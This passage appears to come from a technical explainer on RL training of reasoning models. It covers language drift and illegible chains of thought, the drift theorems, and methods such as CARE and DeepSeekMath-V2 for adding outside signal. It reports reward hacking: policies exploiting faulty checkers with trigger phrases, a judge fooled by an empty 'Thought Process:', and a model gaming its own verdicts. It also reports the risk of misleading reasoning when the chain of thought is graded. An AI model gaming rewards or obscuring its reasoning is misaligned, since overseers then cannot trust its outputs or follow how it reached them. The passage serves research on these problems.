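Both lead to the answer 91, and both earn a reward of 1. Write $z$ for the working text and $y^*$ for the right answer. The expected reward is

$$J = \sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$$

If the policy always answers correctly after either text, moving probability from the readable one to the unreadable one leaves $J$ unchanged.

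The updates still change the probabilities of both texts. Suppose the policy writes the readable text 60% of the time, the unreadable one 10% of the time, and a text that leads to a wrong answer 30% of the time. By the gradient formula from the four-proof example, their scores change in proportion to +0.18, +0.03 and −0.21, so on average training favours the readable text, already the more common one. A single group can instead favour the unreadable text. If only one of eight attempts at a hard problem succeeds, and that attempt contains the odd wording, every token in it gets an advantage of +2.65, including "wanted" and "so-so".

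### Negotiating agents that drifted from English

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, ran into this problem with small neural networks that bargained in English over books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own values for the items, hidden from the other, and scored up to 10 points for what it received. If the two agents recorded different deals, both scored zero. The researchers first trained the networks to imitate 5,808 human conversations, then used reinforcement learning with the points as the reward, which did not assess the wording.

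When both agents learned during this practice, their messages diverged from human language. An offer only has to work on the partner, and a partner that is also learning can adapt to any wording that leads to good deals. Lewis and colleagues prevented this by freezing one agent, so the learner bargained with a partner trained only on human conversations. They also made one supervised update on those conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates. Both measures added outside information about English without scoring any message.

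With these measures, the learner's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues caution that this rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. However, the frozen partner was an imperfect substitute for people. The learner averaged 7.1 points to the frozen partner's 4.2, but only 4.3 to human partners' 5.0.

Some phrases also lost their usual meaning. The strongest agent, which planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, sometimes opened a fluent message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human conversations, these words usually came near the end, and partners rarely kept haggling after them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model therefore learned to associate the words with acceptance.

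### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, is the best-known large reasoning model trained without a reward for the content of its reasoning. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The developers left the content of the reasoning unconstrained because they expected human patterns of reasoning to limit what the model could discover.

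Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The developers point out that the model was pretrained on text in several languages, mainly these two.

A KL penalty should discourage such changes, because it favours text that is likely under the reference policy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used one with a weight of 0.001, but the developers replaced the reference policy with the current model every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run. Any drift up to that point became part of the new reference.

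For DeepSeek-R1, the developers first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They also added a language-consistency reward:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

A 200-word text with 170 English words and 30 Chinese words scores 0.85. Small differences like this can have a large effect under GRPO. If all eight answers in a group are correct, and seven of the texts are entirely in English while the eighth scores 0.85, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65. The only wrong answer in a group of eight would get the same advantage.

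The developers tested the effect of the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on similar examples. Language consistency gradually declined during reinforcement learning without the reward but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. The developers accepted this loss because people preferred the more readable text. One experiment on a small model is weak evidence of how the reward would affect the performance of larger ones. The reward also covers only one kind of unreadability, so a string of unconnected English words would receive the maximum score.

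### Passages that people cannot follow

Mixed languages are still readable to someone who knows both. Jose's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* describes a more severe problem. According to the summary in Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), leading reasoning models sometimes write seemingly nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning. Removing these passages lowered performance considerably, which suggests the models were using them.

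Sullivan and Koller reproduce an example from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. In it, the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" appear shortly before the words "Now final code steps". They also cite a 2026 study by Panfilov and colleagues that found unreadable passages in the internal reasoning of frontier models.

Text can also be hard to read because it follows a system the reader doesn't know. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark while planning in its own algebraic shorthand.

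How much legibility declines depends on how researchers measure it. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) had a language model rate reasoning from 0 to 4, but its table reports averages on a larger scale, with one method at 94.1. Training for correctness alone produced the least legible reasoning in that table, though its average was only 2.1 points below the starting model's. An average can hide a few unreadable passages in mostly clear text.

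*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that earlier studies define legibility inconsistently, and that a text can read smoothly while omitting a step that only a strong model can fill in. It favours testing whether weaker models can use the reasoning. That test is also biased, because a weaker model may fail to follow a clear argument that is too hard for it.

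### What the reward permits

Sullivan and Koller also give a mathematical account. They define language drift as the average KL divergence between human language and the policy:

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of reasoning texts and answers that people would write for problem $x$. They prove that if the reward depends only on the final answer, drift can grow without limit while the expected reward never falls. The policy can make any human-like text arbitrarily unlikely, provided other texts lead to the right answer.

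Supervised training on a fixed dataset has a finite limit, because the loss grows without bound if the policy gives almost no probability to text in the data. The limit depends on the dataset and may be high if the data are odd. It also requires the dataset to stay the same. The models that ended up producing word salad in the retraining experiments were imitating text too, but each generation imitated a different dataset.

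These results describe what the two objectives allow. Sullivan and Koller treat any sequence of policies with non-decreasing reward as a possible training run, whether or not GRPO would produce it.

Their third theorem makes a stronger claim, that any cap on drift also caps the achievable reward. They take this to mean that developers must accept increasing drift to keep improving frontier models with RLVR. But the definition counts the loss of human errors as drift. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, and a policy writes exactly the same correct solutions, in the same proportions, but makes fewer errors:

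| Policy's error rate | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 10% (same as people) | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% | 1.06 |
| Approaching 0 | No limit |

Every solution this policy writes is one that a person might have written, yet its drift grows without limit as its errors disappear.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems too hard for people, human-like reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers, so a policy that reaches the right answers after the same text must be using the words differently. But the policy could instead write a new, correct argument in plain language. People would rarely have written that argument, so it would count as drift even if anyone could read it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable reasoning limits accuracy, a claim Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested experimentally.

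### Drift, shorthand or habit

At least three explanations fit the unreadable text. The odd wording may be neutral drift that neither helps nor hurts, much as a policy drifts under random rewards. It may be a shorthand that helps the model reach the right answer. Or it may be a habit that spread because it happened to occur in early successes.

Jose's removal experiment is the most direct evidence for a useful shorthand. Jiao and colleagues also cite studies that trace part of the gains from RLVR to the tokens where the trained policy differs most from its starting model. But those tokens can be readable. The word "wait", for example, is perfectly clear, and it went from almost absent to frequent during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

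Removing the odd text is also an ambiguous test, because the gaps it leaves are unlike anything in training and could lower accuracy by themselves. The policy may also have come to depend on a notation that is no better than English, so a drop in accuracy would not show that the model needed to develop that notation during training.

Sullivan and Koller's own experiments are relevant to neutral drift and habit. They trained each of three small models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, five times by reinforcement learning on final answers and five times by imitation of written solutions. To measure legibility, they cut each reasoning text at ten points and asked three other language models to guess the final answer from the part before the cut, without seeing the problem. They then repeated the test using the models from the other four runs of the same kind to guess the answers.

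In the table, a negative legibility gap means readers followed the text from reinforcement learning less well than the text from imitation. Untrained models often kept writing new problems after answering, so the starting score counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer is correct.

| Model | Start | After RL | After imitation | Gap, outside readers | Gap, readers from other runs |
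|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The pattern was the same among versions with similar accuracy. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to learn much more. This fits how GRPO works, since it strongly reinforces everything in a rare successful attempt at a hard problem. But the comparison involves only three models, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting score.

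The last column is their evidence that separate runs drift in different directions, as expected from neutral drift and accidental habits. However, runs that imitate the same written solutions are a high standard for comparison, because they should understand one another unusually well. For Llama and Gemma, the gap is also smaller with readers from other runs than with outside readers, so the runs may share some of their drift. Because the readers also differ in ability, the comparison doesn't establish either conclusion.

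Better tests would distinguish the explanations as follows:

| Test | Neutral drift | Useful shorthand | Accidental habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do attempts with the odd text succeed more often during training? | No | Yes, lastingly | At first, by chance |
| Does inserting it at random in attempts by an earlier version of the model help? | No | Yes, if that version can use it | No |
| Does a model trained to write readably reach lower accuracy? | No | Yes | No |

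If developers saved their training rollouts, they would be able to answer the first question by measuring conditional advantage, as Egashira and colleagues did for trigger phrases. The third question matters most for practice and already has partial answers. For example, DeepSeek's language reward did not clearly reduce performance in mathematics, though it slightly reduced performance in coding.

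Jiao and colleagues offer another method, which does not score the reasoning. It uses two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a "senior" that learns and a "junior" that stays fixed. The two write each solution together, and a coin toss determines which of them writes each word. The checker scores the final answer, and GRPO updates the senior only on the words it wrote. If the senior writes something the junior can't continue, the joint solution is more likely to fail. If the models switched only at the ends of sentences, the senior could keep control by never ending one.

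On competition mathematics, the tandem-trained senior solved about as many problems alone as a model trained with ordinary GRPO. When each model took turns writing steps with the junior, the senior kept 99.8% of its solo score with four attempts, while the ordinary GRPO model kept 94.3%. The senior's text was also slightly easier for the junior to predict, with an average loss of 0.118 per token instead of 0.129. Ordinary GRPO with a penalty tying the model to the junior did not achieve the same combination of results.

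At least in this experiment, some of the drift was unnecessary for accuracy. But both trained models stayed very predictable to the junior, so the result doesn't show whether the stranger passages in frontier models are also unnecessary. Jiao and colleagues also note that successful handoffs do not prove understanding, since the junior may correct the senior's errors or solve part of the problem alone.

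### Scoring the reasoning

A more direct remedy is to have a language model grade the chain of thought for clarity. This would give the readable pencil solution a higher reward than the unreadable one, but it also makes the grader's preferences part of the objective. The policy can then raise its reward with tidy headings, confident transitions or familiar-looking steps, even if they played no part in reaching the answer. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the judge accepted "Thought Process:" with nothing after it, and a judge of clarity may have similar weaknesses. Rewards for single proof steps are safer in this respect because Lean checks what each step does rather than how it sounds.

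OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) describes a related risk, that a model may learn to write misleading reasoning if the reward evaluates its chain of thought. For people who want to know how the model reached an answer, clear but misleading text could be worse than obviously strange text, because they would have less reason to doubt the clear text.

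OpenAI therefore intends to keep the chain of thought hidden from automated graders, but Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders saw it during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewers mostly agree with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

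DeepSeek-R1's developers applied each reward to a different part of the output. The helpfulness grader scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness grader scored the whole response, including the chain of thought, and the language-consistency reward applied to the chain of thought alone. Because that reward counts words in the target language, it leaves less room than a judgement of clarity would for text that only appeals to a grader, but it also guarantees much less about whether the text is clear.

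Even honest and readable text has limits as an explanation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each reasoning step affected the final answer, then tested whether the text alone shows which steps mattered. The text showed this reasonably well in incorrect solutions but hardly at all in correct ones.

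## How much outside signal is enough

On large collections of problems, training without an outside signal usually ends in collapse. Providing the correct answer to every problem prevents this, but those answers are the expensive part of RLVR, and nobody has them for open problems. The amount of signal needed depends on its purpose. Stopping a run before it collapses takes far less information than teaching the model an answer it usually gets wrong.

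### Limiting movement and adding knowledge

Suppose a policy answers 12 to a question in 60% of its attempts and 15, the right answer, in 10%. With a KL penalty of weight $b = 1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by about 2.7. If the reward comes from a majority vote, the share of 12 rises to 80% and accuracy falls to 5%. Accuracy rises to 23% if the reward is based on the true answer instead. The penalty limits the harm from the vote and the benefit from the true answer in the same way, because it doesn't depend on which answer is right.

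Stopping early also limits movement, leaving the share of 12 between 60% and 80%. A small problem set, which kept majority-vote training stable in earlier experiments, protects the model's answers to other questions but makes it more certain of 12 on this one. Gupta and Joshi draw a similar conclusion about several newer methods that stabilize training without any outside signal. These methods delay collapse but can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

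### A few true answers to watch the run

A developer can't use a reward for agreement to decide when to stop training early. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

A held-out set with true answers exposes the failure because the policy can't raise its score just by making its answers agree with each other. The set can be small. Shafayat and colleagues used about 170 problems. At 40% accuracy with one attempt per problem, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a collapse but not a decline of 2 points.

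Very little information reaches the model this way. Choosing the best of 20 saved versions passes on at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. By comparison, true verdicts on eight rollouts can supply up to eight bits about a single problem. The held-out set can therefore only identify the best of the policies that a run produces.

Average accuracy can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority-vote training in which models stopped solving 21.6% of problems and newly solved only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Measuring pass@k on the held-out set would help reveal such losses.

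The held-out set also needs a better checker than the one used in training, because the judge that accepted "Thought Process:" as an answer would have given that policy a high score on the held-out set too.

### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He and colleagues measure how long a model trained on majority votes takes to collapse. They record the "model collapse step", at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that the true answers would give. By then the model gives the same wrong answer to almost everything, so nearly every output earns a reward it should not. A model whose favoured answers tend to be right should collapse later, and should also gain more from training on true answers.

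They tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Models that took more training steps to collapse gained more on AIME 2024 after one pass over DAPO with true answers. This step count also predicted the gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did.

To save time, they used a setting that causes collapse quickly but mostly preserves the ranking of the models. The seven runs took 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, a total of 662. Each step had 32 problems with eight rollouts each. At 7,000 tokens per rollout, this comes to 1.19 billion tokens. Seven full training runs come to 6.66 billion, 5.6 times as many.

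He and colleagues list needing no true answers as a further advantage of the method. But their own definition compares each reward with the true one. The longest run covered 6,240 problems, and true answers to a sample of these would probably be enough. A developer might also watch for the same answer appearing on unrelated problems, which requires no true answers.

The seven results also fall into two clusters, 14–22 steps and 112–195 steps. They show that the method can separate poor candidates from good ones, but they are weaker evidence about the ranking within each cluster.

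### True answers for a fifth of the problems

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a method that trains partly on majority votes and partly on true answers, or labels. CARE obtains labels for only 20% of the problems in each batch and chooses those problems during training, which is known as active label acquisition.

Wang and colleagues first looked for the cause of collapse. Accuracy rose and then fell rapidly when they trained on all the majority votes, but it stayed stable when they masked the wrong votes, giving those problems no weight. A correct majority vote gives the same rewards as the true answer, so the masked run was ordinary RLVR on problems where the model's most common answer was already right. This suggests that wrong votes cause the collapse, but masking them requires the true answer to every problem, which limits its use as a remedy.

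Some wrong votes do more damage than others. To measure the damage, Wang and colleagues compare the advantages from the true answer, $A_i$, with those from the vote, $\tilde A_i$:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \tilde A_i)^2}$$

Suppose five of eight rollouts give the majority answer. The gap then depends on whether that answer is right and, if it is wrong, on how many of the other three rollouts are right:

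| Majority answer | Right answers among the other three | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 2.83 |
| Wrong | 1 | 4.88 |
| Wrong | 2 | 5.28 |
| Wrong | 3 | 5.66 |

If no rollout is right, the true label makes every advantage zero. This prevents the harmful update that the vote would cause, but there is no correct output to reinforce. If the three rollouts outside the majority are all right, the true label and the vote give exactly opposite advantages, and training on the vote pushes the policy away from every correct answer it wrote.

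Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so CARE has to predict the gap before requesting a label. It uses two small neural networks, which take as input the model's internal activations, the lengths of its solutions and the spread of its answers. The first network estimates how likely each vote is to be right. In the mathematics runs, CARE keeps the most reliable 10% or 25% of votes, depending on the model, and gives less weight to the less certain votes in that group. The second network ranks the remaining problems by expected gap, and CARE requests labels for those at the top. It discards the rest, which is more than half of the batch. CARE trains both networks on the labels it has already obtained.

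Wang and colleagues trained four models on DAPO for two passes. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. In the column for random labels, the other 80% of problems kept their majority votes as labels.

| Model | Start | Votes only | 20% random labels | CARE, 20% labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
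| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.6% | 26.3% | 26.2% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

CARE closed 55% to 100% of the gap between training on votes and training on true answers. Random labels made almost no difference, and training still collapsed. Training on votes alone appears to do reasonably well here because the stated aim was to find the best version saved during training. That version may come from before the collapse, and identifying it also requires true answers.

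Much of CARE's advantage seems to come from discarding doubtful votes. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that used the true gaps to choose which 20% of problems to label but kept all the other votes. It did worse than CARE on all four models, even though CARE had to predict the gaps. The simpler ways of choosing which problems to label, including random choice, also worked better when the model trained only on the labelled problems. A developer with labels for a fifth of the problems may therefore do better to train only on those than to add unfiltered votes.

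CARE used no votes when training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. The model reached 21.0%, compared with 20.9% with all labels and 3.6% with votes only. That run amounted to ordinary RLVR on a well-chosen fifth of the data. In mathematics, however, removing the reliable votes lowered accuracy.

More labels brought further gains. In mathematics, CARE matched full labelling on the smallest model with labels for 40% of each batch, and exceeded it with 80%. CARE may choose different problems on the second pass, so labelling 20% of each batch could cover up to 40% of the collection. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

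The results also seem to contradict the idea that a later model collapse step predicts larger gains. Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable much sooner than Qwen3-1.7B-Base in the experiments by He and colleagues, but here it gained 26.4 points from training with true answers, compared with 11.8 for the smaller model.

### A fixed set of labelled problems

Other methods start with a fixed set of labels and use them to decide which unlabelled problems to trust. *TraPO* (2025) tracks the model's progress on each problem during training and keeps the unlabelled problems on which progress resembles that on labelled ones. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, it reportedly beat a model trained on 45,000 labelled problems on every benchmark. Majority votes on unlabelled problems can't be a better guide to correctness than true answers, so the choice of problems or other differences in training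 probably contributed.

The random labels in the CARE experiments corrected wrong votes only on the problems they labelled. In TraPO, the labels also help to filter the votes, which may explain why they are more useful there. *GeoMin* (2026) argues that TraPO's filter is too strict, rejecting many unlabelled problems that would have been useful because progress on a single problem fluctuates.

*Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combines a reward based on true answers with rewards that don't need them. On SVAMP, which contains school-level word problems, training collapsed without true answers but was stable with the combined rewards. A 125-million-parameter model reached 44.3% accuracy with the combined rewards, compared with 40.1% when trained with true answers alone. Qwen3-0.6B's average accuracy on three editions of AIME was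 12.3% when trained on labelled problems, 15.6% when trained on unlabelled problems and 17.5% when trained on both.

### Occasional and unreliable checks

A developer can also use an expensive checker on some training steps instead of buying labels for some problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues tried this with the faulty checkers in their arithmetic experiments. Using an exact checker on every tenth step was enough to turn a lasting plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse took an exact checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept writing the trigger that fooled the faulty checker, which still rewarded it on the other steps.

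Another option is to check only the majority answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that rewards this answer only if it can be translated into Lean and proved. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when the reward used true answers, even though the system accepts some wrong answers. The system requires translation and proof search instead of labels.

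Even a poor checker can help if it has limited influence. In another study from the same survey, only 25–39% of the solutions that a tool-based checker approved were correct. Giving approved solutions more weight in the vote still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the same checker as a strict filter made results worse. A strict filter discards every correct solution the checker fails to recognize, while a small extra weight keeps those solutions in the vote and can tip a close vote towards the right answer.

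### When checking is easier than solving

A model may also be able to check its own work if checking is easier than solving. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, given 3, 8 and 25 and a target of 49, one solution is 3 × 8 + 25. Finding the expression may take many attempts, but checking it takes one calculation.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these puzzles. The model wrote an expression and then, when given a second prompt, judged whether it used each number exactly once and reached the target. This judgement determined the reward. Around step 200, the share of rewards that matched the true ones fell as the policy began to exploit errors in its own judging. The share then recovered and settled above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. Both models reached higher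 accuracy on new puzzles than they did with a confidence reward.

A judge can be informative even if its match rate is only slightly above 50%. Suppose 40% of the expressions are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Then 56% of its verdicts are correct, and J is 0.25. Right expressions are more likely to be rewarded than wrong ones, so the average update favours them.

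This experiment falls between external and intrinsic rewards. The model made every judgement itself, so nothing outside it corrected a wrong verdict. But each judgement had a definite answer that the model could compute. Whether 3 × 8 + 25 equals 49 does not depend on how often the policy writes that expression, whereas a majority vote depends only on how often the policy gives each answer. A model that is poor at finding expressions may still be good at arithmetic, and rewards based on its arithmetic then train it to find correct expressions.

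The wording of the second prompt mattered a lot for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which learned only when a detailed prompt told it to reject empty answers and not to solve the puzzle again. An instruction-tuned version worked with either prompt and improved from just above 60% to over 80%, so the method may need a model that already follows instructions well. Countdown doesn't need a model as judge, because a few lines of code can check every answer perfectly.

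### Training a proof checker on human grades

Proofs in ordinary language have no such simple check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers often declare proofs valid despite obvious flaws. They therefore trained a checker before using it to train a proof writer:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had a model write solutions. Mathematicians graded a sample of these as 0, 0.5 or 1, using written criteria.
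2. A language model learned to analyse each proof and predict its grade. Its reward was one minus the difference between its grade and the mathematicians' grade.
3. This reward had a loophole, because the checker could give a flawed proof the right grade while citing errors that did not exist. Mathematicians therefore graded some of the checker's analyses as well, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those grades. The developers then multiplied the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's score.
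4. The proof writer trained with the checker's grade as its main reward.

The extra training raised the average quality score of the checker's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately it graded proofs. But the meta-verifier supplied both these scores and part of the reward, so some of the increase may come from the checker learning to write what the meta-verifier scores highly, rather than from better analyses.

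The proof writer also has to grade its own proof. If $s$ is the checker's grade, $s'$ the writer's own grade and $m$ the meta-verifier's score for the writer's self-assessment, the reward for a correctly formatted output is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

With $m = 1$, this gives:

| Checker's grade | Writer's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
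| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A correct proof earns the most, and admitting that a proof is wrong earns more than claiming that it is right. But the formula measures honesty by agreement with the checker. If the checker misses an error and gives the proof a 1, a writer who reports the error gets 0.88 instead of 1.

As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the checker needs newly labelled proofs to train on. The developers automated the labelling. The checker analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a flaw. The proof gets the lowest grade from any analysis, provided enough of the analyses with that grade pass the review. If no reported flaw survives review, the proof gets a 1. The developers discard unclear cases or send them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced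 human labelling entirely, and the developers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

Repeated analyses help if they make different mistakes. If each has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of 64 will find it 99.9% of the time. But if they all have the same blind spot, 64 are no better than one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judging models made such similar errors that their combined votes were worth about two independent ones.

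DeepSeekMath-V2 gets outside information from the competition problems, the grading criteria, the two sets of human grades and the experts' checks on the automatic labels. Once human labelling stops, further rounds use computation to apply what the checker has learned to new proofs. The rule that the shares of outside data in each round of retraining must add up without limit applies only to imitation, so it doesn't settle how long this can continue.

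Mathematicians also graded the final proofs, which provides an independent test. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. To get these results, it kept a pool of candidate proofs for each problem, starting with 64, and revised them for up to 16 rounds, analyzing each proof 64 times. The proofs that the mathematicians judged complete had passed all 64 analyses.

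The result was therefore strong despite two rounds without human labels. But Shao and colleagues do not state how many proofs the mathematicians graded for training, or compare versions trained with more and fewer human grades, so the minimum number of grades needed is unknown.
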